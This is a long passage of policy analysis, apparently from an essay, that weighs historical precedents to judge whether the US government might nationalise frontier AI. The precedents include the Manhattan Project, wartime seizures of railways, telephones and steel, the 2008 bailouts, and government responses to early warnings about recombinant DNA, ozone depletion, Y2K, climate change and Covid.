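The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to manage both military and civilian work, and made the government the owner of all fissionable material and of the plants that could produce it, apart from small research facilities. This ruled out private nuclear power stations, because a reactor makes plutonium as it runs. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own and operate reactors under licence, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons and owned the reactor fuel for another decade.

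For predicting what governments would do about AI, 1946 may be a better precedent than 1942. The country was at peace, and legislators chose state ownership partly because the technology was dangerous. But they did so almost a year after Hiroshima, when nobody could doubt the danger. They also had very little to expropriate, because they acted before a private market had opened. Taking models and data centres from companies with millions of customers would be much harder.

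### What officials were afraid of

Fear of Germany recurs throughout the project's history. Szilard wanted secrecy to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, and Gosling attributes Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 to the belief that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have it. Bush judged uranium research by whether it would help in the war. Groves made his decisions with the aim of having a bomb ready before the war ended.

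None of them argued that the government should take charge because atomic weapons might end humanity. Their motive was what the AI debate would call strategic advantage, or the fear that someone else would have it. Building an American bomb first was a sensible response to that fear.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason went away. Allied investigators dispelled the fear of a German bomb in 1944, but by then the United States had other reasons to finish the weapon, including the war in the Pacific and the enormous sums already spent. It went on to use the bomb against Japan. Officials who started an AI project because they feared China might likewise find it hard to stop if China turned out to be far behind.

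### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project did face one worry about human extinction. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer was leading a small group of theorists in Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react to form oxygen and carbon, releasing a great deal of energy. If a bomb started this reaction and it heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might burn the whole atmosphere. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalls that Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

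Bethe, meanwhile, calculated whether the nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Emil Konopinski repeat the calculation more thoroughly at the Los Alamos laboratory. The physicists compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy the heated air would lose as radiation. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and the losses still exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion, written up in 1946, that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely at any temperature. They still thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

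Work on the bomb continued while they tried to quantify the risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer believed that the threat of a German bomb left them no other option. The worry may even have helped the project grow. Teller told Web of Stories that Compton treated a concern from the Berkeley discussions, apparently this one, as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate site.

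The best-known part of the story, Compton's limit on acceptable risk, is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would rather have accepted slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity, and that he had set a limit on the odds he would tolerate. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million and Horgan as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any chance of igniting the air. So the strict limit that Hendrycks and colleagues contrast with today's tolerance for risk may never have governed a decision.

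If Bethe is right, the physicists did not knowingly gamble with everyone's life, because by the time of the first test they had good reason to think it posed no such risk. But they kept working before they had the answer, and the people who checked the danger were also the people building the bomb. Bethe could settle most of the question with known physics and a few days' work. No comparable calculation exists for whether people could control a superintelligent system, so an AI project that continued while waiting for an answer might never get one.

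Other decisions made during the project give little reason to expect a state to be more careful than companies. Compton began building Fermi's experimental reactor under a sports stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that the reactor would not go out of control in the middle of the city. To save time, Groves also skipped the pilot plants that engineers would normally build before full-scale ones. This haste came from the race with Germany rather than from competition between firms, and nationalising AI would not remove a race with China.

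### Other countries had the warning too

Scientists in at least five countries knew about fission by 1939 or soon afterwards, but only the United States built a bomb during the war. Gosling briefly describes what happened in the other countries.

Britain is the strongest evidence that taking the bomb seriously was not enough for a government to build one. Its scientists produced the report that convinced the Americans, and its leaders took the idea seriously, but the country was fighting for survival and lacked the resources for a full programme. It reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists across the Atlantic. Germany had the earliest start, since fission was discovered in Berlin, and its scientists pursued the research. But the government never formed a coherent strategy, and Germany was hardly closer to a weapon in 1945 than in 1939. The Soviet programme became more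 active towards the end of the war and tested its first bomb in 1949. Japan built several cyclotrons, machines for experiments in nuclear physics, before shortages made the work a lower priority.

These countries all faced a war and a possible enemy bomb, so neither explains why only the Americans succeeded. The early American response was no more impressive than anyone else's, but the United States had spare industrial capacity, factories that no enemy could reach and, after July 1941, a plan that its leaders trusted. This suggests that many governments could become convinced of the danger from AI and still be unable to run a project of their own. They would have to join someone else's, as Britain did, or try to restrain it.

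### How AI differs from the bomb

The most obvious difference is that the Manhattan Project took place during a war. Roosevelt approved production a year after Pearl Harbor, and it's hard to imagine Congress funding a secret of that size in peacetime. Spending on Apollo reached the same share of GDP without a war, but Congress funded it only after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Rivalry can apparently replace war as a motive to some extent, but this is again a precedent for racing for advantage, not for acting out of fear of extinction.

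A bigger problem for the analogy is that companies may no longer need the government's money. In 1942 only the government could pay for the plants. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, expected an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to be effectively beyond companies' means too, and noted that no AI laboratory then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. But Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that 0.4 per cent of American GDP, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, had become about $122 billion a year. They also considered twice that amount, which matches NASA's peak share, and found that American companies' spending on AI chips was already heading for a similar level.

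A government could still bring the country's AI chips together in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling them would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if nobody bought any more. With Apollo-scale investment as well, they thought a national project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. They did not predict that this would happen, and they assumed there would be no political resistance and no war over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from. Their estimate gives officials who want to win a race a reason to take over, but officials worried about losing control might regard the two years' acceleration as the worst feature of the plan.

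Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that AI has thousands of uses, whereas the bomb had one. Martell writes as a former insider, having been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think secret, centralised development would slow the spread of AI through the economy and destroy public trust, as they believe the association with weapons did for nuclear power. They would prefer something like Apollo, an open civilian programme that funds research, education and energy. Such a programme would be a large government effort, but it would leave companies in charge of their models, so it would not count as nationalisation.

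One reply is that the state eventually loosened its nuclear monopoly, letting companies run reactors after 1954 while it kept the bombs. This split worked partly because a power station and a warhead are different objects, and inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material. With AI, the same model might write a company's software and design a weapon. To separate civilian from military uses, a government would have to rely on rules about access, which would be much harder to police. Chessen and Martell are also arguing about what the United States ought to do, but frightened officials might still accept the economic damage.

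AI and the Manhattan Project differ less on secrecy than they first appear to. Chessen and Martell call the worldwide spread of AI knowledge since 2017 irreversible, while many Manhattan Project workers did not know what they had been making until they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. But nuclear physics had been an open science too. Joliot published his result in the spring of 1939, and by the middle of 1940 Bush had stopped American publication in the field. Levin and Maas accept that AI research has been far more open than the wartime bomb project, but doubt that this has to last. They add that a government could hide a project by secretly supporting private companies and spreading the work across many sites. But it could not recall methods that are already public. Bush acted before anyone had published a workable bomb design, whereas a government that imposed secrecy on AI now would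 protect only the latest improvements.

The analogy holds best for physical bottlenecks. The bomb needed uranium ore, of which 1,200 tons were already stored on Staten Island, and vast plants to separate the useful part. By the end of the war the Tennessee site was using one-seventh of the country's electricity. Frontier AI needs advanced chips and a great deal of power. Berg and Ho estimate that their national training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. In both cases a government can control the work by controlling a few scarce inputs. But uranium had few other buyers, while the chips already run products that people pay for.

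In 1942 the government also had to bring together physicists from universities and people from DuPont who knew how to build chemical plants. Frontier AI companies today already employ the researchers, run the computing and sell the results, so officials would be taking over a working organisation and might disrupt it. They could at least keep its staff and managers in place, as Groves did with his contractors.

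### Why a plan mattered so much

Levin and Maas explain the project's timing by arguing that money speeds up a technology only when scientists have broken the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. Had the US government spent 40 per cent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, scientists knew which work to fund. Levin and Maas expect states to lose interest in cooperating on AI, perhaps quite suddenly, once the remaining research can be divided up in the same way.

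The history fits their account. American spending barely rose after Einstein's warning but increased quickly after the MAUD draft. A less famous project lacked a roadmap. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what Levin and Maas say would now count as AGI. The agency misjudged how close it was to that goal, and the effort failed.

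A government that feared losing control of superintelligence would need two roadmaps, one for building the system and one for keeping it under control. Frontier companies might persuade officials that they have the first. If nobody has the second, even the most frightened officials would have nothing like the MAUD draft to act on, and a large state project would mostly speed up progress towards what they fear.

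### What one case can support

The Manhattan Project shows that the United States can put a new technology under state direction quickly and at great expense. But we can't infer from this one case how often a government would do so. Even if American governments took control of only one in five dangerous new technologies, that one would be the case everyone remembered.

It is just as hard to tell which circumstances were essential. The United States faced a world war and an enemy that might have been ahead, and it had a credible design, no existing industry and a public that didn't know about the project. All of these favoured government control, so the events of 1939 to 1946 can't show which mattered most. A forecaster who thinks it was the enemy can expect a repeat if American officials come to believe that China is about to build superintelligence, while one who thinks it was the lack of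 an industry should expect officials to work through the existing AI companies.

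## When the United States has taken over other industries

The bomb project had almost no companies to displace, so it is weak evidence of what Washington does when it wants to control an industry that private owners already run. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* describes many such cases, from the railways in the First World War to General Motors in 2009. Hanna favours public ownership and wrote the history to support a takeover of fossil fuel companies. He includes cases in which the government took control without buying anything, which is useful here because the prediction about AI is also about control.

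| Industry | Trigger | Had the harm happened? | Legal basis | Form of control | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | War traffic overwhelmed the network | Yes | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Federal direction; companies kept ownership | 26 months; returned |
| Radio, 1917 | Entry into the war | No | Radio Act of 1912 | Navy ran some stations, closed the rest and bought companies' assets | Until after the war; a new private company, RCA, took over in 1919 |
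| Telephone and telegraph, 1918 | Fear of strikes and spies | No | Resolution of Congress, July 1918 | Post Office direction; companies kept ownership | One year; returned |
| Synthetic rubber, Second World War | Japan cut off natural rubber | Yes | Wartime powers of a federal lending corporation | State-owned plants, run by private companies | More than a decade; sold in 1955 |
| Steel, 1952 | A strike was about to start | No | Emergency powers claimed by the president | Federal direction; companies kept ownership | Eight weeks; returned after a court ruling |
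| Airport screening, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | Yes | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Federal agency with its own staff | Stayed federal |
| Mortgage firms, an insurer and carmakers, 2008–09 | Financial crisis | Partly; the firms were close to collapse | Rescue legislation, bankruptcy law and others | Large shareholdings or direct control | GM sold by 2013; two mortgage firms still under control a decade later |

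In three of the seven cases (radio, telephones and steel), the government took control before the harm it feared had occurred. The country was at war each time. The harms were also familiar, such as a strike or an enemy listening in, so officials did not need a theory about the future to believe in them.

### The railways

Hanna notes that in 1917 the railways employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the American economy. In August 1916 Congress had given the president the power to take them over in wartime, but Woodrow Wilson did not use it when the United States entered the war in April 1917. Railway executives formed a board to coordinate traffic themselves. Meanwhile, freight heading for the Atlantic ports brought the network close to collapse.

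In late November the board ordered the companies to share their locomotives, freight cars and terminals everywhere east of Chicago, according to Financial History (2024). A week later the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, told Congress that voluntary measures could never do enough. It suggested that the government either suspend most antitrust law, so that the companies could operate as one, or take possession of the whole system. Wilson took possession on 28 December.

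Wilson (1917), in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, praised the railway executives' zeal and ability, but explained that running the lines as a single system shifted earnings from some companies to others. The board had no authority to compensate the losers, and several companies had already suffered by following its orders. Aschenbrenner sees a similar problem for AI laboratories that slow down for safety. Wilson solved the railways' problem by promising each company its average net income over the previous three years. An AI company's investors are paying for future growth, so they would find the same offer much less generous.

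The takeover left much of the railways' day-to-day management in place. Wilson put his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, but told the companies' boards and staff to carry on as usual unless McAdoo ordered otherwise. Most owners thought the terms fair or even generous and did not fight the takeover in court. Government control became unpopular later, when McAdoo raised wages, put up rates by 28 per cent and still ran a large deficit. The unions wanted the government to buy the railways outright, but Congress refused.

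The federal government returned the railways to private control on 1 March 1920, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. Martorelli (2024) calls federal control a reasonably successful but controversial experiment, and says that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War. The government did seize the railways for 19 days around the start of 1944 to avert a strike, but it commissioned their presidents as colonels and left them in charge.

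### The telephone system

The telephone network was in much better condition than the railways when the government took it over on 31 July 1918. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) traces the idea of government ownership to long before the war. Supporters thought the telegraph, and later the telephone, belonged with the post, as in most other countries. By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph, and committees had reported in favour sixteen times, but the network was still private. Albert Burleson, Wilson's Postmaster General, had been campaigning for public ownership since 1913.

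The war gave Burleson a better argument. In June 1918 he told Congress that the government needed to control the wires to keep spies from using them, and warned that a large part of the system might be paralysed. Telegraph operators were threatening to strike against Western Union, which refused to recognise their union. The company's president testified that he saw no need to take over the telegraph, and even less to take over the telephone.

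Supporters presented the bill as a precaution that would let the president act at once in an emergency. Wilson promised to use the power only in a telegraph strike. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4, and two days later the union called off its strike at the request of the Secretary of Labor. Wilson signed the bill on 16 July and used the power six days later anyway.

This is the clearest case in the table of the United States taking over an industry before anything had gone wrong. But it is weak evidence that fear causes takeovers, because the officials who asked for it had wanted public ownership for years, and the war mainly helped them persuade everyone else. Something similar could happen with AI if officials who already want a state project, perhaps for its military value or its profits, use the danger to win votes for it.

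The Post Office was unprepared to run the network. It made the companies sign contracts giving it control over their operations and revenue, and changed little at first. Later it merged competing networks and raised prices. Burleson also held down wages, which led to a strike and cost him the support of organised labour. Service was poor, though his defenders blamed wartime shortages and a surge in demand. The government gave the network back after a year. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments struggle to oversee industries that need heavy investment and whose technology is changing quickly. Frontier AI fits that description at least as well as the telephone did.

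Control was also much cheaper than ownership, because the government paid the owners an annual sum instead of buying the networks. A document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* values the Bell telephone system's physical property at about $1.2 billion and describes the cost of purchase as the main public objection to keeping the networks permanently.

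### The steel mills

Harry Truman considered steel essential to the Korean War. In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the main companies began negotiating a new contract, but the companies would not raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. Truman referred the dispute to his Wage Stabilization Board, and the workers postponed their strike at his request. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that largely favoured the union. The companies rejected them, and the union prepared to strike.

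On 8 April Truman announced that his Secretary of Commerce would take over the mills. The companies sued immediately. Government lawyers argued that a president could seize property on his own authority in an emergency, and that the courts could not intervene. A district judge rejected this, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and he returned the mills.

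The strike Truman had tried to prevent then went ahead, and 600,000 workers stayed out for seven weeks. He considered seizing the mills again under a different law. In the end the workers got roughly the pay and benefits the board had recommended, and the companies got a large price increase.

Truman had no doubt about the danger, but his seizure of the steel industry failed, which shows that a takeover needs more than a president's conviction. Hanna points out that Congress had neither declared war nor authorised the seizure. Much of Congress and the press opposed it, the companies ran an intense publicity campaign, and Truman was politically weak after dismissing General Douglas MacArthur. Yet he had seized 195 railways in August 1950 to avert a different strike, and the Army controlled them until 1952. A president who feared that an AI laboratory was about to lose control of its system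 could face the same kind of opposition as Truman did over steel, and the danger would be harder to demonstrate than a strike with a set date.

### Keeping an industry running

In most of these cases, the government took over an industry to keep it running. Wilson needed trains for troops and supplies, and Truman needed steel. During the Second World War, Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber, so the government paid for synthetic rubber plants and hired private companies to run them.

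Hanna's list of wartime seizures includes about 3,300 coal mines, several textile mills and parts of the Montgomery Ward chain of shops. Soldiers had to carry Montgomery Ward's chairman out of his office. Towards the end of the war the government was seizing about one plant a week. Many seizures followed a strike, or an employer's refusal to accept a ruling on one. Some were very short. The Army took over Philadelphia's transport system in August 1944, after white workers struck against the promotion of black colleagues, and returned it two weeks later.

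A government that feared losing control of superintelligence would want to slow or stop its development, so these precedents are a better guide to how officials would act if they wanted to build it before China does.

The Navy's control of radio combined a takeover with a ban. Wilson invoked his power over radio on the day the United States declared war. The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network, closed all the others, and made amateurs take down their aerials. It also protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits, because companies had been blocking one another's technology. A government could similarly run the leading AI systems itself and forbid the rest.

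After the war, Congress refused to let the Navy keep control of radio. The Navy had antagonised companies and amateurs, other departments wanted control for themselves, and members of Congress were angry that it had bought private companies' assets. But the Navy would not let the industry go back to American Marconi, which it believed was under British control. It asked General Electric's lawyer to form a company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's assets in exchange for shares and became a private monopoly. To prevent foreign control, RCA's charter limited foreign shareholders to 20 per cent and required its directors to be American citizens.

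### When only part of an industry was taken over

The takeover of airport screening is the closest example of one intended to prevent a danger. Before September 2001, private companies did the screening with poorly paid staff who seldom stayed long, and the hijackers got through their checkpoints. Conservative Republicans wanted to keep the companies and supervise them much more strictly, but Congress instead created a federal agency, which recruited and trained about 60,000 people within a year. If the researchers at a frontier AI laboratory left after a takeover, the government would find it much harder to recruit and train replacements.

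The government treated the airlines very differently. It gave them $5 billion in aid and offered up to $10 billion in loans and guarantees, sometimes in return for the right to buy shares, but it rarely tried to control them. It took over only the task that had failed. If an AI company let a dangerous model be stolen, the government might similarly take charge of security or testing while the company continued to develop models.

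The US government was also selective during the financial crisis. It bought shares, ordinarily without voting rights, in 707 banks. It reserved stronger measures for firms close to collapse, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about 40 per cent of American mortgages. It took 77.9 per cent of the insurer AIG and 60.8 per cent of a new company formed from General Motors' better assets. It also required GM's chairman to resign as a condition of the rescue.

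Even then, the government tried not to look like an owner. It took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac through a legal arrangement called conservatorship. It also obtained the right to buy about 80 per cent of their shares but did not use it. Hanna cites the legal scholar Steven Davidoff Solomon, who says formal ownership would have added trillions of dollars to the government's debts. The government put its AIG shares in a trust.

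These firms had little choice because they needed public money to survive. An AI company with willing investors could refuse to give up control in return for money, so the government would have to compel it. The rescues are a better guide to what might happen if an AI boom ended in a crash.

### Strategic technologies that stayed private

The government has also helped to create technologies of great military importance, such as aircraft, without taking over the companies that made them. In June 1941 Franklin Roosevelt authorised the seizure of a North American Aviation plant after a strike, but he did not nationalise the industry. By 1969 military aircraft makers depended so heavily on government contracts and research money that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued they were not really private and should be nationalised. When Lockheed was in serious financial trouble two years later,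 the government guaranteed nearly $250 million of its loans, and its shareholders kept ownership of the company.

Computing followed a similar course. The armed forces paid for some of the first American electronic computers and were among the industry's best customers, but companies such as IBM owned the business. The government was more worried about the spread of cryptography. Its export rules long treated strong encryption as a weapon, and it relaxed them around the end of the 1990s, as ordinary businesses came to need the technology. Officials believed that encryption could do serious harm in the wrong hands, but they tried to restrict it without taking over the companies that made it.

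*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) compares aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Leung calls these strategic general purpose technologies because they have many uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. In her account, the state relies on companies for the most advanced products and helps pay for research. As a technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from spreading it to foreign adversaries.

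Leung predicted that the state would become more willing and able to control AI, through tools such as export controls, and expected AI companies to face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national defence. That is closer to soft nationalisation than to an AGI Manhattan Project. She also argues that governments now depend on global companies for technologies that state-funded laboratories once supplied, and that economic ties make it costlier for any country to isolate itself.

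Her cases are a better guide to what usually happens than a list of takeovers, because she chose them by the kind of technology. But there are only three, and all are American. The fear that an enemy might use encryption also differs from the fear that an AI system might act against everyone. Export controls can help keep encryption from an enemy, but they do nothing about a dangerous AI system in an American data centre.

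### Emergencies without takeovers

All seven takeovers in the table happened during a war, after an attack or in a financial crisis. It would be easy to conclude that an emergency makes a takeover likely, but the table can't show that, because every case in it is a takeover. What the prediction needs is

takeovers that followed a perceived danger ÷ all perceived dangers.

The table can't show how often officials responded to comparable dangers with a takeover, because it lists only some of the takeovers and doesn't count the dangers. Even if these seven were the only takeovers, the rate would be 50 per cent if officials had faced 14 such dangers over the period and 5 per cent if they had faced 140.

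The same problem makes it hard to identify causes. War is probably important, since five of the seven takeovers happened in wartime, but most American companies stayed in private hands during those same wars. Hanna is somewhat surprised that the Great Depression, one of the worst economic crises in the country's history, did not lead to widespread nationalisation of existing companies. The government lent money and set up new public enterprises instead, though one of these, the Tennessee Valley Authority, did buy most of the generating plants of the largest private power company in Tennessee.

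Comparing takeovers with similar cases in which owners kept control is more informative than looking at takeovers alone. The federal government ran the railways for 26 months during and after the First World War, but for only 19 days during the Second. After the September 11 attacks, it took over airport security screening but not the airlines, and in 2008 it took a controlling stake in AIG but not in most banks. Each comparison involves much the same emergency or the same industry, so the emergency alone can't explain what officials did. They seem to have been more willing to take control when private firms had already failed at a task the government thought essential.

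By that standard, a warning about superintelligence would be a weak trigger on its own, since the companies would still be producing what their customers and the armed forces wanted. However, the steel and railway cases involved no warning of human extinction, and officials could respond differently to one. A sample of catastrophic warnings, including those that no takeover followed, would be a better test.

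## How governments have answered early warnings of catastrophe

In a small sample of six cases, credible experts described a possible catastrophe before most people could see it coming. Their warnings concerned recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, asteroids, the year-2000 computer fault, climate change and pandemics.

Governments often wait for a focusing event, meaning a visible accident, attack or demonstration that makes a danger plain to officials and the public. Writers on AI usually call this a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes warning shots as events that could convince people who want more evidence, often by doing harm short of extinction. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes need an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics at the same time, but a focusing event supplies only the problem.

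| Danger | Expert warning | First public money | First binding measure | Focusing event in between | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | US advisory programme, October 1974 | US guidelines for grant-holders, June 1976 | None | Funded and regulated; banned a few experiments |
| Ozone depletion | June 1974 | NASA research, 1975 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978; treaty, 1987 | None before the US ban; the ozone hole, 1985, before the treaty | Regulated, then prohibited |
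| Asteroid impact | 1980 | Small search grants, by the 1980s | US law setting NASA a search target, 2005 | A comet hit Jupiter, 1994 | Funded |
| Year-2000 fault | 1971 | US pensions agency's repairs, 1989 | Presidential order to US agencies, 1998 | None | Repaired their own systems; left companies to repair theirs |
| Climate change | 1965 | Already funding research | Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | The hot American summer of 1988, a weak one | Taxed, subsidised and set limits |
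| Pandemics | 1992 | US surveillance programme, 1995 | Revised international health rules, 2005 | SARS, 2003 | Funded; during Covid-19, also closed businesses and bought vaccines |

No government responded to any of these warnings by taking over the industry behind the danger. But only four of the cases involved an industry that could be taken over, since the others concerned natural threats such as asteroids and viruses. Even if governments took control after one such warning in five, there would be a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of finding no takeover in four independent cases. Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb did lead to state control, but the government wanted the bomb for itself.

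### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack raised concerns about work by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was joining DNA from different species. Some of the DNA came from a virus that can cause tumours, and Pollack feared that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in human intestines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, but he postponed further work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

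By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* foreign genes for antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did within three months. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which had collapsed. The biologists, however, all observed their moratorium.

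In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most participants agreed that research should resume under safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. The NIH turned their recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

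These guidelines came 23 months after the letter, without an accident to speed them up. The NIH could enforce them easily because it funded most of the research and could withhold the money. Companies that didn't take NIH grants didn't have to follow the guidelines, although many did so voluntarily. Governments can't enforce rules on privately funded AI companies by withholding grants.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the NIH. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban all recombinant DNA research there, including Harvard's. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium in the summer of 1976, extended it by four months and appointed a citizens' board, which recommended letting the work go ahead. The council then passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to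 none. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, with fines of $200 a day, and banned the most hazardous experiments. The National Library of Medicine is therefore mistaken when it writes that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law.

The dangers that scientists feared at Asilomar turned out to be effectively nonexistent. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, adds that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace also found that Asilomar plausibly averted regulation. If so, prompt action by the people closest to a danger can make governments less likely to step in, and AI companies that want to avoid nationalisation have reason to act promptly too.

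A focusing event came much later, in 1999, when a patient called Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial of gene transfer, a treatment that grew out of this research. Even then, the government responded with closer supervision. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) records that investigators found several failures of oversight, and that the drug regulator announced a new monitoring plan the following year.

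### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Congress told NASA to study the problem in 1975, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Manufacturers could easily switch to pumps and other propellants.

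CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and the chemical industry delayed limits on these uses for years. The science also began to seem less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that promised cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

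Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, initially promising to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

The United Nations Environment Programme had been bringing governments together for years before they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit ozone-depleting substances. US Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dropped its opposition because it expected to profit from substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries comply, with an initial budget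 of $160 million over three years. The world has since phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a verified ban, which a government frightened of superintelligence might prefer to nationalising the companies that build it. Governments banned CFCs but left the companies that made them in private hands. They did so during the Cold War, with the Soviet Union taking part. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so a government that gave them up did not have to worry that a rival would secretly keep making them and leave it defenceless.

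### Asteroids, computers and the climate

Asteroids are the only case in which a government clearly recognised a risk of human extinction in advance. In 1980 scientists proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it eventually did. For years the search cost only a few million dollars annually. Nobody had to give up a profitable business, so officials could act on a remote danger without provoking opposition.

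The year-2000 fault arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations did little until the late 1990s. The US government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and the Commerce Department estimated the country's total cost at around $100 billion. Congress also protected companies from some lawsuits to encourage them to share information about repairs. No disaster prompted this work, but everyone knew the deadline, whereas nobody can give officials a date for superintelligence.

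Climate change shows how long governments can accept a warning without acting forcefully on it. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers described the danger from carbon dioxide in 1965. Rich countries agreed to binding limits on emissions only in 1997, in a treaty the United States never ratified. Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, yet it owns two-thirds of its largest oil company, Equinor, which still produces oil and gas. A state can therefore believe in a danger, own a company that contributes to it, and keep that company operating for the money.

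### Covid-19: late, then vast

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses Covid-19 to argue that governments can respond suddenly to a threat. He recalls despairing in late February and early March 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt" but dramatic, and expects something similar with AI.

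Scientists had warned about new infectious diseases for decades before COVID-19. SARS, caused by a related virus, spread between continents in 2003, and health authorities contained it within four months. Governments strengthened the international reporting rules in 2005. That November, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided $3.8 billion the following month. The United States was still badly unprepared when the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Congress approved $8.3 billion on 5 March, and about $2.2 trillion three weeks later, roughly 265 times as much.

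Most of the $2.2 trillion Covid package that Congress passed in March 2020 went on the economic damage, through cheques to households, unemployment benefits and loans to businesses. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop vaccines, began in May with about $10 billion, less than half a per cent of the March package. Covid would be a much better precedent for the prediction that governments would nationalise frontier AI if Congress had spent the $2.2 trillion on taking over hospitals and drug companies.

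Instead the government mostly bought what it needed. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, and paid Moderna for both research and doses. Both companies remained privately owned. President Trump used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators under a $489 million contract. By December 2020 Americans were getting vaccines that had not existed a year earlier, so a government could get results quickly without owning the laboratories.

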